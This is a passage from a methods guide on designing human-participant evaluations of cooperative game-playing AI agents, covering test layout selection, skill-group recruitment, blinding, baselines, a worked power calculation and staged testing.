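For new claims, *Principles and Guidelines* sets a threshold of p < 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. Keeping the same chance of detecting a real difference then requires about 70 per cent more data. Whatever the threshold, readers should compare the published paper with the registered plan. An unexplained change of main outcome is a strong reason to doubt the result.

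### Let someone else choose the kitchens

Developers know which kitchens their agent does well in, and even honest developers may favor those when choosing a test. An outsider who knows the claim but not the agent's results can choose the kitchens instead. Drawing kitchens at random from a generator suits a claim about an average, while designing them by hand makes it easier to cover different kinds of teamwork. A test of twenty could have sixteen random kitchens and four designed by hand. Some should have wall layouts that the agent has never seen.

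The outsider keeps the kitchens private until the developers have frozen the agent. Before the freeze, a few people who won't be in the final test should play each kitchen in pairs and with a partner that stands still. If pairs do no better than a person with a motionless partner, the kitchen can't show much about cooperation.

If no outsider is available, readers at least need to know who made the decisions. *Principles and Guidelines* asks researchers to state who had authority over the design, analysis and publication, and to disclose any support from a company whose product they are testing.

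### Recruit novices and experts separately

The 2022 Hanabi study showed that the best partner for beginners may not be the best for experts, so an average over all participants can depend on who happens to sign up. Setting a quota for each skill group avoids this.

Hu and colleagues let their participants classify themselves and ended up with only two newcomers. A short skill test before the first game is more reliable. The experimenter can then randomise the order of agents within each skill group, so every agent meets a similar mix of people.

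Showing that an agent's advantage is larger with novices than with experts takes far more people than showing the advantage itself, about four times as many by the estimate in *Principles and Guidelines*. Most studies have enough people to report results for both groups, but not enough to claim that the groups differ.

Experts are also expensive. Hu and colleagues paid theirs for waiting as well as playing. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues studied legal work with law students because practising lawyers cost too much. Substitutes like these are acceptable if the study's claim is about the substitutes themselves. The sample also stops matching the plan if many more people drop out of one skill group than the others, or after meeting one particular agent.

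### Randomise the order and hide who is who

People improve as they play, so half of them should start with agent A and half with agent B. Neutral names help prevent prejudice. Siu and colleagues called their agents only the "first bot" and "second bot". *Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), an online study of two agents, showed each agent in two colours so that participants would judge it afresh in later rounds.

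Response times can reveal an agent's identity. In *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026), a study of video calls, one participant who spotted the AI within ten seconds explained, "It was super laggy." Hu and colleagues made their Hanabi agents pause longer when the agents were less certain of the best move, as a person might. In Overcooked, long pauses would change the game, so it is better to run every agent through the same server and match their reaction times.

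If some of the partners are people, participants should not know which, because how people perceive an AI teammate affects the team's performance (*Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task Affects Team Performance*, 2025). Researchers can withhold this without lying by telling participants that each partner may be a person or a program. If researchers do deceive participants, they need an ethics board's approval and must tell participants the truth afterwards.

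After the last game, the tester can ask participants which partners they thought were programs. The answers mean little without knowing how often participants mistook human partners for programs. In *The Social Blindspot in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), participants correctly identified 30.8 per cent of their AI teammates but also took 27.6 per cent of their human teammates for AI, so their guesses carried almost no information. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) also looked for a small group among its 786 participants who could reliably tell the difference, and found none. Both studies used text conversations. Movement in a kitchen game may give an agent away more easily, so each new game needs its own check.

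The person who analyses the results can work blind too, with the agents labelled only by letters until the main analysis is finished.

### Include human pairs and a simple program

The natural human comparison for an agent is a stranger from the same pool of participants, playing in the same kitchens without chat.

Human pairs are awkward to organise because both people have to be online together, and if one is absent, the whole game is lost. *Perception of an AI Teammate* began with 36 teams of two or three people, but the researchers had to drop six teams (17 of the 95 participants) because someone in each had missed a session. The tester should recruit spare people and decide in advance what to do when a partner disconnects.

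Comparing a trained agent with a simple rule-based program shows whether training achieved more than a few hand-written rules could. In Hanabi this is a demanding comparison. In the larger study by Siu and colleagues, the rule-based SmartBot received teamwork ratings similar to those of an Other-Play agent, whereas in 2021 its ratings were clearly higher. Some off-belief learning agents were among the highest rated. Because the rule-based program never changes, later studies can use it as a reference point.

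### Score first meetings separately

Participants should learn the controls alone or with a partner that is not in the test, so that their first game with each agent is also their first meeting with it. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (2025) compared ways of introducing people to an AI teammate, including a practice round with the agent. Practice with the agent is therefore part of what the researcher is testing.

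Siu and colleagues had each person play four games with one agent and four with another, then left the first game with each out of the analysis. They also told participants that those first games would not affect their pay. That is reasonable for a study of how people feel about a partner once they know it, but it excludes the games needed to support a claim about strangers. A tester who wants to study both can count every game toward pay and report the scores by game number.

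When people play their first game with the second agent, they have already practiced with the first agent. To check whether this affects the result, the tester can compare only the first game each person played with either agent. This comparison uses half as much data and is no longer paired, but if it reverses the result, the order of play probably matters.

### Measure more than the score

Besides the average score, a report should include the share of games that failed completely and the lowest results by person and by kitchen. It should also include people's opinions, because the score is a poor guide to them. Siu and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.20 between the score and people's ratings of teamwork when they left out a bot that played at random, so the score accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in ratings. With the bot included, the correlation rose to 0.35. Adding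 one very weak agent can make two measures seem more closely related than they are among agents anyone would consider using.

Workload matters because a team can score well while the person does all the adapting. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* measured it with the NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire on factors such as mental demand, effort and frustration. The researchers also quizzed participants on what the agent would do, such as whether it would detour to identify nearby targets. Poor answers after many games would suggest that people were coping with the agent without understanding it.

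To find out what annoys people, Siu and colleagues added a button for reporting a partner's questionable move. Of the clicks made after an agent played a card, 43 per cent were for cards the agent should have known would fail. Developers can fix a specific fault like that more easily than they can act on a low rating. But with this many measures, one will often favour the new agent by chance, so the main conclusion should rest on the outcome named in the registered plan.

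### Publish failures and raw games

Studies in which an agent did badly are less likely to be published. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review, warns that this bias may make some methods look more effective than they are. In the registered plan, researchers can promise to publish whatever the result. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) calls on researchers to release records of both successful and failed sessions.

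A useful record of a game contains every move with its time, the layout, the training run, the order of play, the person's skill group and their ratings. The consent form has to allow this, and someone has to remove identifying details from written comments. Readers can then check that the number of games matches the plan. For example, Siu and colleagues explain that 245 people finished their experiment but server problems lost four people's scores.

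### Two kitchens or twenty

The plan also has to specify how many people, kitchens and training runs to use. In this example with invented figures, the outcome is the difference between two agents' scores, and its standard deviation is 20 points across kitchens, 15 across people, 10 across training runs and 30 across episodes.

In the first design, 80 people each play in one of two kitchens, with five training runs per agent. In the second, 40 people each play in two of twenty kitchens, with ten runs. Everyone plays one game with each agent in each of their kitchens, so both designs produce 80 pairs of games. The variance formula introduced earlier gives:

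| Source of variation | 2 kitchens, 80 people, 5 runs | 20 kitchens, 40 people, 10 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Layouts | 20² / 2 = 200 | 20² / 20 = 20 |
| People | 15² / 80 = 2.8 | 15² / 40 = 5.6 |
| Training runs | 10² / 5 = 20 | 10² / 10 = 10 |
| Episodes | 30² / 80 = 11.3 | 30² / 80 = 11.3 |
| Total variance | 234 | 47 |
| Standard error | About 15 | About 7 |

The second design halves the standard error with half as many people. A real difference must be about 2.8 standard errors to have an 80 per cent chance of being detected at the usual 0.05 threshold. That is 43 points (about two soups) in the first design and 19 points in the second. Recruiting 800 people for the first design instead of 80 would lower its standard error only from 15.3 to 14.9. The first design's real uncertainty is also larger than the table shows, because two kitchens are too few to measure how much kitchens vary.

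The first design is adequate for a narrower claim about agents that will only work in those two kitchens. In that case, the layout term disappears and the standard error is about 6.

The second design requires someone to build twenty kitchens and train twice as many agents. Only four people play in each kitchen, so the difference between the agents in any one kitchen has a standard error of 17 or 18 points. If the new agent seems to do badly in a kitchen, that kitchen needs a retest with more people before anyone draws conclusions from it. If each person's second kitchen comes after they have met both agents, only 40 of the 80 pairs are first meetings. Using only those 40 raises the overall standard error from 6.8 to 7.6, which is still half that of the first design.

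### Objections to testing with people

The most common objection is expense, which is a serious problem when testing with experts. Beginners cost less than many developers may expect. Zhang and colleagues paid an average of $19.46 an hour on Prolific, and at that rate an hour with each of 40 people costs about $780 before the website's fees. Siu and colleagues paid at most $30 per person. Besides their budget, Hu and colleagues were limited by the difficulty of finding enough well-meaning players and managing anonymous games between people. Shared software for matching players would help with those two problems more than larger payments would.

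Critics also point out that nobody can repeat a human study exactly, because a new agent needs new participants and people change as they get used to AI. But others can do much of the checking without new participants if they have the raw games, by rerunning the original analysis or trying a different one. Anyone who runs another study to see whether the result holds with new people should expect a smaller effect. *Principles and Guidelines* reports that in the social and behavioural sciences, effects in repeat studies are typically less than half the original size. Including the same simple program in every study would help separate changes in the agents from changes in the people.

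Online participants often differ from the eventual users, and recruiting more of them doesn't solve this. An office worker playing for twenty minutes may tolerate an agent that a warehouse worker would hate after a week. A sensible compromise is to run the main test online and a smaller one with real users. If the agents rank differently in the two tests, the online result doesn't support a claim about the users. If the rankings agree, some doubt remains because the second sample is small.

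Tests become less useful once published, because developers can train on the layouts and the recorded games. *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar problem with tasks that researchers have timed people doing, which no longer reflect important work and which AI can now do alone. The tester can publish the procedure and results but keep some of the kitchen layouts private. The next study can then use the private layouts alongside new ones to check whether the new ones are harder.

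*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which tried out a laboratory protocol with volunteers, concludes that statistical power and formal hypothesis tests make no sense for studies of how AI changes what people can do. It favours describing in detail how behaviour changes. This is good advice for an early study, when nobody knows what will go wrong. But a tester who claims that people do better with A than with B needs to tell readers how large the difference might be. A confidence interval does this without forcing a yes-or-no verdict, and the tester can still describe what people did. For small samples, *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends stating what the study does and does not have enough power to show.

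### Test in stages, with people last

Most agents have faults that a cheap test without people can find, so starting with people would be wasteful. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* also recommends simulated partners for early development, if researchers have validated them. Each stage in the plan below supports a broader claim than the previous one, except the pilot, which only checks whether the test itself works.

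| Stage | Partners and kitchens | What a good result allows the tester to claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cross-play | Separately trained agents, in kitchens used for development | Agents trained this way can work with one another here |
| 2. Artificial partners | A varied held-out pool and human proxies, in new kitchens set aside for this stage, plus unit tests | The agent copes with these kinds of partner in kitchens like these |
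| 3. Pilot | About ten people, who do not return | The instructions, software and questionnaires work |
| 4. Main test | New people, in the outsider's kitchens | People like these do better with A than with B when they first meet it, in kitchens like these |
| 5. Repeat | Another team, a different group of people and new kitchens | The advantage does not depend on one team, one group of people or one set of kitchens |

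An agent that does no better than a random one in the second stage should go back to its developers. The second stage is much less useful for choosing between competent agents. Siu and colleagues took each agent's average score when paired with a mixed pool of other programs and compared it with the ratings people gave the agent. The correlation was 0.37 with the random bot included and 0.05 without it. The simulated scores separated the random bot from the rest, but barely predicted which of the other agents people would like working with.

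The tester should include several agents in the main test, at least one of which had only moderate scores in simulation. If people do best with that one, the artificial partners were a poor guide, and the recorded games can help improve them. But once the tester uses those games for development, the people who played them are no longer held-out, and the tester has to recruit new people for the next main test.
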